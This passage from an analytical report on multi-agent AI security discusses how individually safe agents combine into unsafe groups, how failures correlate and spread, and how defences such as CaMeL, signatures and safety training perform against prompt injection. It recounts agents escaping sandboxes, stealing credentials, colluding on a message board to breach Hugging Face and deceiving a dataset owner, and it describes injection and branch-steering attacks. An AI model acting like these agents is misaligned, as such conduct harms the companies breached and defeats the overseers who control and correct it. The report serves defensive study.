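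The 193 threats listed by Nguyen and colleagues are the least based on measurement. A language model proposed about 1,700 candidates, and a certified specialist checked whether they were plausible. The researchers were still searching the literature for evidence on each threat. They scored OWASP's work on agents highest of the 16 frameworks, at 65.3 percent coverage, but also state that no framework covers most of any single category. The 65.3 percent is probably an average score, because the two statements would contradict each other if it were the share of threats addressed.

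### How safe agents can form an unsafe group

Suppose the calendar agent can read the director's appointments but can't contact anyone outside the company. Ana's assistant can write to outsiders but can't open the director's calendar. Ben asks whether the director can join the meeting on Tuesday.

1. The assistant asks the calendar agent, which replies that the director will be in Oslo to discuss buying a competitor. Company policy allows this, because the agents are colleagues.
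2. The assistant tells Ben that the director can't come and gives the reason. Company policy allows this as well, because answering invitations is the assistant's job.

Ben now knows about a secret takeover. Neither agent could have leaked it alone, and nobody attacked them.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) expresses this pattern mathematically. Here, *r* is the ability to read the director's calendar, *s* is the ability to send outside mail, and *L* is the leak. Together, *r* and *s* make *L* possible. An agent with only one of these abilities can't reach *L*, but a group that has both can.

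If a rule needs two abilities together, checking each agent separately doesn't guarantee that the group is safe. If every rule needed just one ability, any forbidden result would trace back, step by step, to a single starting ability. The agent with that ability would be unsafe by itself, so checking each agent would catch the problem.

Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied dangerous combinations of privileges for decades, but presents the proof as the first for systems assembled from AI capabilities. With the same mathematics, one can quickly test a particular group by pooling all its abilities and applying the rules until nothing new appears. But someone has to write the rules, and Ana's company would have had to foresee that combining calendars and email could lead to a leak. A strict rule would then forbid the combination altogether, even though most appointments are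 harmless.

Joint requirements are common in agents' work. Spera found them in 42.6 percent of 900 records of agents using several tools. Most are presumably harmless, such as a travel itinerary that needs both a flight and a hotel, so the figure does not measure danger.

Security specialists already use Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" as a rule. Help Net Security describes it as the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. A single injected prompt can make an agent with all three steal data. In a network, three agents could each have one of these properties, so checking each agent separately would find nothing wrong.

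Harmless answers can also combine into a harmful one. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) tested this by giving agents separate tables of invented data. One table might match customer numbers to names, another might match them to purchases, and a third might hold insurance claims. By questioning each agent in turn, an attacker could infer that a named man with no diagnosed heart condition was monitoring his heart. The test set had 119 scenarios, some sensitive and some harmless. When the agents had no special defence, the attacker succeeded in more than 60 percent of the sensitive ones. The experiment gave the attacker a correct plan each time, so real attackers would probably succeed less often.

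Combining models can also weaken the protection that refusals provide. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues cite an experiment by Jones and colleagues with a capable model that refused harmful requests and a weaker one that did not. Each model alone produced vulnerable code less than 3 percent of the time, but together they produced it 43 percent of the time when an attacker divided the work between them.

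Even so, a group of agents is not necessarily less safe than its members. In the Hugging Face breach, one agent gave up a plan to deceive a dataset's owner because another vetoed it.

### How rare misbehaviour adds up

The numbers in this calculation and the ones after it are hypothetical. Let *p* be the chance that an agent misbehaves on a given day, and *n* the number of agents. One agent behaves well with probability 1 − *p*. If the agents are independent, all of them behave well with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one misbehaves is

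1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

The formula for an attacker's repeated tries also gives the chance that at least one agent in a network fails, with the number of agents replacing the number of tries. If each agent's chance of failure, *p*, is one in 10,000, the chance of at least one failure is about 10 percent with 1,000 agents and about 63 percent with 10,000. With 100,000 agents, a failure is practically certain. A company can therefore have very reliable agents and still expect regular failures.

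The formula assumes that every agent has the same *p*, that *p* stays the same from day to day, and that agents behave independently of one another. The last assumption is the least realistic for copies of one model. They share training and weaknesses, and often instructions and tools, so a situation that misleads one copy is likely to mislead others. The identical branch names in Anthropic's software experiment were a harmless example of copies behaving alike. Agents that exchange messages also influence one another directly.

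If each agent's average risk stays the same, such correlation makes incidents rarer but larger. In all three cases below, 10,000 agents each have an average daily risk of one in 10,000, so the long-run average is one misbehaving agent a day.

| What causes the misbehaviour | Chance of any incident on a given day | Average number of agents in an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Independent chance | 63% | 1.6 |
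| A shared condition, present on 1% of days, that gives each agent a 1% chance of misbehaving | 1% | 100 |
| A shared condition, present on 0.01% of days, that makes every agent misbehave | 0.01% | 10,000 |

Correlation also makes an incident-free record weaker evidence of safety. A hundred days without an incident would be almost impossible if the agents were independent, but it would happen 37 percent of the time in the middle case and 99 percent of the time in the last case, where any incident would involve every agent the company has.

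### When a behaviour spreads

For behaviour that passes from agent to agent, a useful number is *R*, the average number of agents that each affected agent affects in turn:

*R* = number of contacts × chance of passing it on to each.

Suppose each affected agent contacts four others and has a 20 percent chance of affecting each. Then *R* is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, so one agent affects 0.8 others on average, they affect 0.64 more, and so on. The average total, including the original agent, is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5. Outcomes vary widely around this average. In 41 percent of cases the first agent affects no others, while a few outbreaks grow well past five agents.

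If the chance rises to 50 percent, *R* is 2, and the expected number of newly affected agents doubles each round, from one at the start to 1,024 in the tenth round. About 9 percent of such outbreaks still die out, because the first few agents may fail to pass the behaviour on. The threshold for growth is *R* = 1, which with four contacts means a 25 percent chance.

These results depend on several assumptions:

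- Each affected agent contacts four agents that nobody has yet affected, and does so in only one round.
- Every contact has the same chance of success, independently of the others.
- The behaviour does not change as it spreads.
- Nobody intervenes.

In a real network, growth slows as agents run out of new contacts. The experiments with self-propagating instructions also showed that the chance that an agent passes something on varies greatly with the model and the setting, so a rate from one experiment can't simply be put into the formula for another network.

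The number of contacts can matter more than persuasiveness. An agent that posts on a board with 1,000 readers needs to convince only one reader in 500 for *R* to reach 2. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents used a board that was closer to this case than to a chain of private messages. A few agents may also have far more contacts than the average, and converting one of them would matter much more than converting a typical agent.

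### Four lessons from recent incidents

The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation between AI systems, drew four lessons from the Hugging Face breach, AISI's test and the GTG-1002 espionage campaign. Anderson published them on August 26, before the outside investigators' findings on the breach were available, and marked several claims as speculative.

Anderson gives a sound argument that individually safe agents often don't form a safe group, but some incidents support this claim better than others. GTG-1002 split a harmful plan into innocent-looking jobs, which is a clear case of the problem. But people designed that split, so it shows how an attacker can exploit the problem rather than how agents create it themselves.

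The Hugging Face breach is a poorer example, because its agents were not safe to begin with. As Anderson concedes, they were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for a way around their task. Anthropic's four cases also show that single agents can break into real companies without encouragement from others. In the Hugging Face breach, the group added shared exploits, speed, and reassurance that "peers" were doing the same. Anderson also cites more direct evidence from a study by Shen and colleagues, in which organisations of agents often behaved less ethically than the same model alone.

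Failures can be correlated even among agents that misbehave only in particular situations, such as when they face an impossible task. Anderson argues that a model with no secret bad goal could still be dangerous if one situation caused many copies to misbehave at once, either because they share an environment or because they persuade one another. Many safety arguments focus instead on a model that secretly pursues one bad goal everywhere.

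The arithmetic supports this, as does the fact that most tasks on the message board were never solved. But only a small share of the agents joined the board, so the failure was far from universal. Most of the others may never have found it, so their absence doesn't show that they would have refused. The agents in the breach both faced similar tasks and read one another's messages, and nobody has measured how much each of these two causes contributed.

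Anderson's prediction that rogue groups will tend towards more ambitious goals has the least support. Anderson argues that agents with ambitious goals recruit more because they need more help, and that the groups which survive attempts to remove them will be the most persistent. But Anderson admits that the agents in the breach had the modest goal of doing well on a test. They sought help because their tasks were impossible, not because their goals were ambitious.

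The argument about survival also requires something to pass from one group to the next. OpenAI cleared the first board and agents soon built another, but new copies of the same model facing the same obstacle could have done that without inheriting anything. Training on runs that used the first board might have passed something on, but nobody has shown that it did. In the experiments on mind viruses, harmless beliefs spread among more kinds of model than harmful ones did, which gives no sign that ambition helps an idea spread.

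Developers will struggle to prevent poor coordination, conflict and collusion all at once. Training agents to cooperate may make them defer too readily to a group, and training them to compete may make them exploitative. Rewarding each agent for its own contribution may encourage agents to claim credit for others' work or to hide their own so that other agents can't take it.

The vending-machine tests of Claude are good evidence for the danger of competitive training. The evidence for the danger of cooperative training consists of OpenAI's own explanation and experiments on other models. The warning about credit is a prediction, and no case has been observed. Developers can sometimes improve scepticism and trust together, since Mythos 5 did best on Anthropic's tests of both.

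## Defences and what tests of them show

A defence can limit which systems an agent can reach, what it may do there, what outside text can make it do, or which messages it acts on. Researchers have repeatedly tested defences against hostile text on standard benchmarks. Much of the evidence for isolation and narrow credentials comes from incidents where they were missing.

### Isolation and shared services

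A sandbox is only as secure as the services an agent can reach from inside it. In July 2026, OpenAI's shared package service gave its agents a way to reach the internet. It also let them communicate with one another, because agents can exchange messages through anything that one can change and another can see.

After the breach, OpenAI removed the package service from its sandboxes, initially blocked all their outgoing traffic, and required each sandbox to run in its own small virtual machine. A virtual machine is a simulated computer, which makes it harder for a program inside to reach the real one. A virtual machine isn't enough by itself, since two agents had already taken control of the ones around their sandboxes on July 9. OpenAI's longer-term plan therefore combines several layers of defence for its riskiest tests.

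| Layer | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Virtual machines around the agent's code | Keep the agent away from the machine that hosts it |
| Network limits on each sandbox | Restrict which systems the agent can contact |
| Separate network limits on the whole cluster | Block traffic even if an agent takes over its sandbox |
| Restricted or replaced supporting services | Close routes around the other limits |
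| Protected network settings | Stop an agent from opening a new route for itself |

The layers help most if they fail independently. Suppose an agent has a 10 percent chance of getting past each of two layers. If the layers are independent, it has a 1 percent chance of getting past both. If one stolen administrator credential opens both, the chance stays at 10 percent. Even 1 percent is high for a company that runs 10,000 agents, because about 100 of them would get out, and any of those could tell the others how.

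One possible weak point is a service that supplies stored copies of web pages, which high-risk tests may still use. Other research work may use it to fetch live pages if OpenAI approves. In May, agents used a service of this kind to create a repository on Hugging Face and set up a relay there. OpenAI has since tightened the rules and plans to have its own models attack the new system regularly. Its August report describes the design but gives no results from such attacks, so outsiders cannot judge how well the system works.

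### Credentials with short lives and narrow powers

One way to apply least privilege is to give each agent its own credential, which expires quickly and covers only the current task. Separate credentials let investigators see which agent did what and cut off one agent without stopping the rest. If a credential is stolen, its narrow permissions and early expiry limit what the thief can do and for how long.

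OpenAI's timeline of the breach shows how much a credential's lifetime can matter. The agents took a key to Hugging Face's VPN at 20:18 on July 11 and used it to join the company's private network at 22:59 the next day, almost 27 hours later. A key that expired after an hour would have been useless by then, unless the agents could fetch a new one from the same place. But they posted the first credentials from a Hugging Face worker only 26 minutes after getting them, so an hour would sometimes have been long enough for the agents.

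On July 9, OpenAI's rebuilt package service instead issued agents with access tokens that lasted a year, without identifying who was requesting them. The tokens' limited permissions helped for a while, because the agents tried to use them to get administrator access and failed. They gained control of the service four days later through a different flaw.

The survey *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) calls ordinary API keys inadequate for agents that act on their own. It describes a move towards giving every agent a verifiable identity traceable to a responsible person or company. That would help establish who is accountable, but somebody would still have to decide what each agent may do.

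Software can try to make that decision while the agent works. A defence called Progent adjusts which tools an agent may use as its task develops. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defence, reports that an agent using Progent completed 59 of the 97 ordinary tasks in AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated office errands.

Progent did much worse on longer tasks. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents 60 tasks in which an agent has to change its plan as it learns more, such as when a checkout page requires it to log in first. Depending on the model, agents completed 3 to 25 percent of these tasks with Progent and 10 to 60 percent without a defence. Progent chose permissions poorly when there were many tools, and its mistakes accumulated until it blocked nearly everything useful. Narrow permissions are therefore easiest to apply to an agent with a fixed job, such as looking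 up free hours in a calendar.

### How CaMeL separates plans from data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, prevents outside text from choosing an agent's actions. It uses two language models and a layer of ordinary software, as Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*. If Ana asked a CaMeL assistant to read Ben's latest email and invite him at a time that suits them both, it would work roughly like this:

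1. A planning model reads Ana's request and a description of the tools. It writes a short program that opens Ben's email, finds the days he suggests, checks Ana's calendar and sends Ben an invitation.
2. Ordinary software runs the program and opens the email. The planning model never sees what the email contains.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the days Ben suggested.
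4. The software records that these days came from an outsider's email. It keeps such a record for every piece of data and anything derived from it.
5. Before each tool call, the software checks the records against the company's rules. A rule might forbid sending private calendar entries to anyone outside the company.

Suppose Ben's email also contains a hidden instruction to forward Ana's other messages. The instruction may mislead the second model, which can't send anything, but it never reaches the planning model, which could add a forwarding step. The program therefore keeps to its original steps, however persuasive the email is.

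CaMeL's guarantee about actions does not depend on a model detecting the attack. A filter has to recognise an attack to stop it, and attackers who adapt to a filter usually get past it. CaMeL's guarantee doesn't cover the values inside the plan, so hostile text could still make the second model return the wrong day or address. Only the rules in step 5 protect against that. Somebody has to write those rules, and a company that makes them too strict will block ordinary work or ask its staff to approve so many actions that they stop reading the requests.

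### What CaMeL costs

*SecureClaw* reports that none of AgentDojo's 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for a rival defence. The rival's developers ran this comparison, using an adapted version of CaMeL's published code. Other researchers describe the drop in completed tasks with CaMeL on AgentDojo as fairly modest, so its size probably depends on the model and the setup.

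AgentDojo also suits CaMeL, because an agent can plan most of AgentDojo's tasks completely in advance. Li and colleagues found that only six of the 97 tasks required replanning, whereas every task in their own benchmark did. These are their results with GPT-4o. *Spotlighting* marks outside text so that the model can recognise it, ProtectAI is a filter, and DRIFT makes a plan in advance but can approve some changes to it.

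| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| ProtectAI | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL completed no tasks with any of the four main models. Its perfect security score on this benchmark therefore means little, because an agent that does nothing would get the same score. DRIFT offers the best compromise among the defences that stopped nearly all attacks, but it still cut the agent's usefulness by almost half.

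Li and colleagues told the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, which was hard on cautious defences, because a real assistant could ask Ana before departing from its plan. The test also used a standard attack that Li and colleagues consider weak against the newest models, so a determined attacker might do better against DRIFT or Progent than the table suggests.

Better planning can recover some of the lost usefulness. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. The planning model can't see the screen, so it has to prepare for many possible situations. Its programs contained about 40 branches on average, compared with about four on AgentDojo.

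Foerster and colleagues report that the protected agent kept up to 57 percent of a leading model's performance. That figure comes from 109 tasks, of which the agent solved 62 when it had five attempts at each, but only 31, or 28 percent, on the first attempt. Five attempts are useful if someone can tell which one worked, but an agent that sends an email or pays a bill on each attempt can't simply try again.

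*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) reports that a newer design, COBRA, solved 36 of 86 matched tasks, compared with 22 for the version by Foerster and colleagues. COBRA had up to five attempts at each task, while the older version seems to have had three, so the extra attempts may explain part of the difference. The comparison is therefore only weak evidence that better planning will reduce the loss in task performance. COBRA also solved fewer than half of the tasks, which limits its usefulness as an assistant.

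Foerster and colleagues also demonstrated CaMeL's remaining weakness. They disguised an advertisement as a routine notice that the agent's plan allowed for, and the agent clicked it and went to the attacker's site. The agent followed its plan, but false information made it take the wrong branch. They tried two extra checks on what the agent saw, and their attacks got past both. Adding branches makes a plan more useful but gives an attacker more places to steer the agent.

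### Protected agents can still fool one another

Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that a team of agents can be unsafe even if each of them runs CaMeL. They built a system in which a lead agent asked one agent for information about job applicants and told another to send a summary to a colleague. They planted a hostile instruction in the applicant database.

The database agent and the lead agent both treated the hostile instruction as untrusted text and followed their original plans. But the lead agent copied the summary containing that instruction into its request to the third agent. The third agent, also obeying its own rules, treated the whole request as trusted instructions from its user. Its planning model read the hostile instruction and added a step to its program, and the agent emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

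The paper argues that this weakness is general, and that protecting each agent separately cannot guarantee the safety of a system of this type if it has more than one agent, at least one tool returns untrusted text, and the agents can pass on what their tools return.

The multi-CaMeL defence sends instructions and data through separate channels. The receiving agent's planning model receives the instruction to send a summary, but not the summary itself. Peters-Gill and colleagues compared the designs on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo.

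| Protection | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| CaMeL in each agent | 0.2% |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% |

Running CaMeL in each agent already stopped nearly all these attacks, so the benchmark gives only slight evidence that the extra channel is necessary. The attack on the applicant database is stronger evidence, because it shows that an attacker who understands the gap can use it. Multi-CaMeL made the agents less useful, but the loss was modest for the most capable of the five models. The experiments enforced no rules about where data could go, so they tested only whether attackers could change the agents' actions.

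The separate channel also works only if both agents use it. Ana's company could require it for the assistant and the calendar agent, but could not make an agent at Ben's firm keep track of which words came from a stranger.

### Knowing who sent a message

On OpenAI's improvised message board, any agent could post under another's name. Authentication prevents this by letting the recipient check who sent a message. *PCM* (2026), which proposes a new format for messages between agents, points out that authentication leaves the main problem unsolved, because the sender's claims are often what the recipient should doubt. For example, a hijacked calendar agent can send a false report under its own name.

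Authentication can make matters worse by giving false claims more weight. In *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models claims that would justify a protected action, such as a claim that an expense payment had been approved. Each claim was worded the same whether it was true or false, so the models could not tell which it was. Claude Sonnet 5 and Nemotron 3 Super acted on false claims 33 to 42 percentage points more often when the message showed that an authenticated sender had been given authority over the matter. They also acted on true claims more often, by similar amounts, so the label made them more trusting but no more accurate.

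That experiment combined the sender's identity and authority. Zhu and colleagues later tested verified identity without the authority and found that it did not increase reliance on false claims in any of three models. Nemotron became much more cautious, while Claude and Llama 4 Maverick did not change. The authority may therefore have mattered more than the identity, although the two experiments used different tasks.

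Zhu and colleagues also put a check in the tool that carries out the action. The tool requires valid signatures from the right people, regardless of the model's judgement. When the signatures were invalid, Nemotron and Llama still requested the protected action in more than half of the trials, and the tool blocked it every time. The blocking follows from the design, but the frequency of the requests shows how much the check was needed.

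Requiring two signatures out of three makes fraud harder because an attacker must compromise two signers. But a signed claim can still be false. In a separate test, a false claim passed the check because it had enough valid signatures from compromised signers. *PCM* tries to reduce this risk by attaching records of what an agent's tools did. A separate service signs the records, and the agent never holds the signing key, so it can't forge them.

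### Labelling messages from other agents

A simpler defence is to label text that came from another agent. Lee and Tiwari tested this against their self-propagating instruction, Prompt Infection, by adding the sending agent's name to the start of each reply. The label alone reduced the attack's success rate by only 5 percent. This fits other evidence that labels have little effect on how models treat text that sounds like a command.

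Combining the label with other defences worked much better.

| Defence combined with the label | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Special symbols that mark agents' text | 0% |
| An instruction never to change the user's request | 3% |
| Repeating the user's request after each agent's reply | 16% |

The zero success rate may not hold for other attacks or models. Without the label, the special symbols also stopped every attack in Lee and Tiwari's first test, but 76 percent of attempts succeeded after they made a simple change to the attack. They wrote all their attacks by hand and acknowledge that an automated search might get past the label too. They tested GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, and newer models might respond differently to both the attack and the defence.

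The survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) predicts that safety will depend more on knowing where text came from than on making models better at refusing. The evidence supports this when software enforces the distinction between sources, as in CaMeL or the signature check. It is much weaker when a model receives a label showing the source and has to decide how to treat the text.

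### Resisting attacks and cooperating

Developers can also train agents to be wary of messages from unofficial sources. OpenAI plans more training of this kind after its agents accepted requests from strangers on the message board, but its August report gives no results yet. Such training is difficult because many useful requests from colleagues are unexpected, and an agent that distrusts every unexpected request will work poorly with others.

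Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) measured this trade-off in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, presented at the AI conference AAAI. They simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents and gave one agent a malicious instruction intended to cause an explosion, counting a run as safe if the explosion did not happen. In a separate test, they counted how many strange but harmless requests the agents accepted.

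The researchers tried two defences. *Safety instructions* told agents to beware of suspicious messages. *Vaccines* were false memories of the agent safely handling a different malicious request. Each defence had a passive version, in which the agent only refused, and an active version, in which it also tried to stop the malicious instruction from spreading.

| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
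|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive safety instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active safety instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccines | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccines | 90.0% | 87.6% |

Safety instructions made the laboratory safer but the agents much less cooperative. One version of GPT-4o accepted only 17 percent of harmless requests, down from 92 percent. The vaccines did not reduce cooperation on average, so the study does not show that every effective defence must do so. The vaccines may have avoided this because an example of a refused request taught the agents what to refuse more precisely than a general warning did.

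Active vaccines had the best average, but they beat active safety instructions by only four runs out of 180, which could easily be chance. The effects of the defences also differed widely between models. Safety instructions made GPT-3.5 Turbo less safe, for example, and passive vaccines did nothing for GPT-4o mini.

Peigné and colleagues measured cooperation only roughly, by whether the agents accepted odd requests. They did not test whether the agents did better or worse at their research, which is what a laboratory would care about. They used only 12 malicious instructions and models from 2024 or earlier.

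### OpenAI's test of its public safeguards

OpenAI reports a preliminary finding that the harness and instructions of its public products cut attempts to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold, compared with the brief, general instructions it uses to test research models.

The result is plausible. OpenAI's production instructions tell the model to stay within bounds, and in Anthropic's replays of its own incidents, a direct note from the operator stopped Claude Opus 4.7 from engaging with a real company's system. But instructions do not always work so well. In *ClashBench*, the protective instruction had only a small effect.

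OpenAI's report omits most of what a reader needs to judge the size of the effect. It says the rate "can" drop this much, which may describe the best result rather than the average. It does not give the two rates or the number of runs, and it names the production harness as ChatGPT's in one place and Codex's in another. The number of attempts that would remain after a hundredfold drop also depends on the starting rate. If 5 percent of agents tried to break out without the safeguards, 0.05 percent would try with them. That would still be ten agents out of 20,000, and one agent was enough to start the main message board in July.

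A developer that runs such a test after an incident already knows what to look for. The test can show that a safeguard would probably have reduced a known problem, but not that anyone would have used it at the time or that it would work against a different problem. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison on the research model. Independent testers could measure the harness and the instructions separately, on situations that OpenAI had not seen, and publish the failures along with the successes.

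Companies can also monitor agents while they work, which gives staff a chance to step in when the other defences fail.

### Standards

Most published standards work on agents is advisory. OWASP's list of ten risks for agents gives developers a common vocabulary and a set of precautions, but OWASP is a nonprofit and cannot require anyone to follow the list. A customer can make it binding on a supplier by writing it into a contract.

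NIST is a government agency but not a regulator, and private companies can generally choose whether to follow its guidance. Its request for information on agents and its analysis of the replies impose no duties. The guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in four other countries is also advisory.

The tests of defences show where established security principles are hard to adapt to agents. A standard can easily require a separate credential for each agent, because an auditor can check whether a company has issued them. Requiring agents to resist prompt injection is harder. A company could meet that requirement with a filter that stops only older attacks, or with a design that blocks every attack but also prevents the agent from completing any of its users' tasks. A useful standard would have to specify who the attackers are, how many attempts they get and how much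 ordinary work the agent must still complete.
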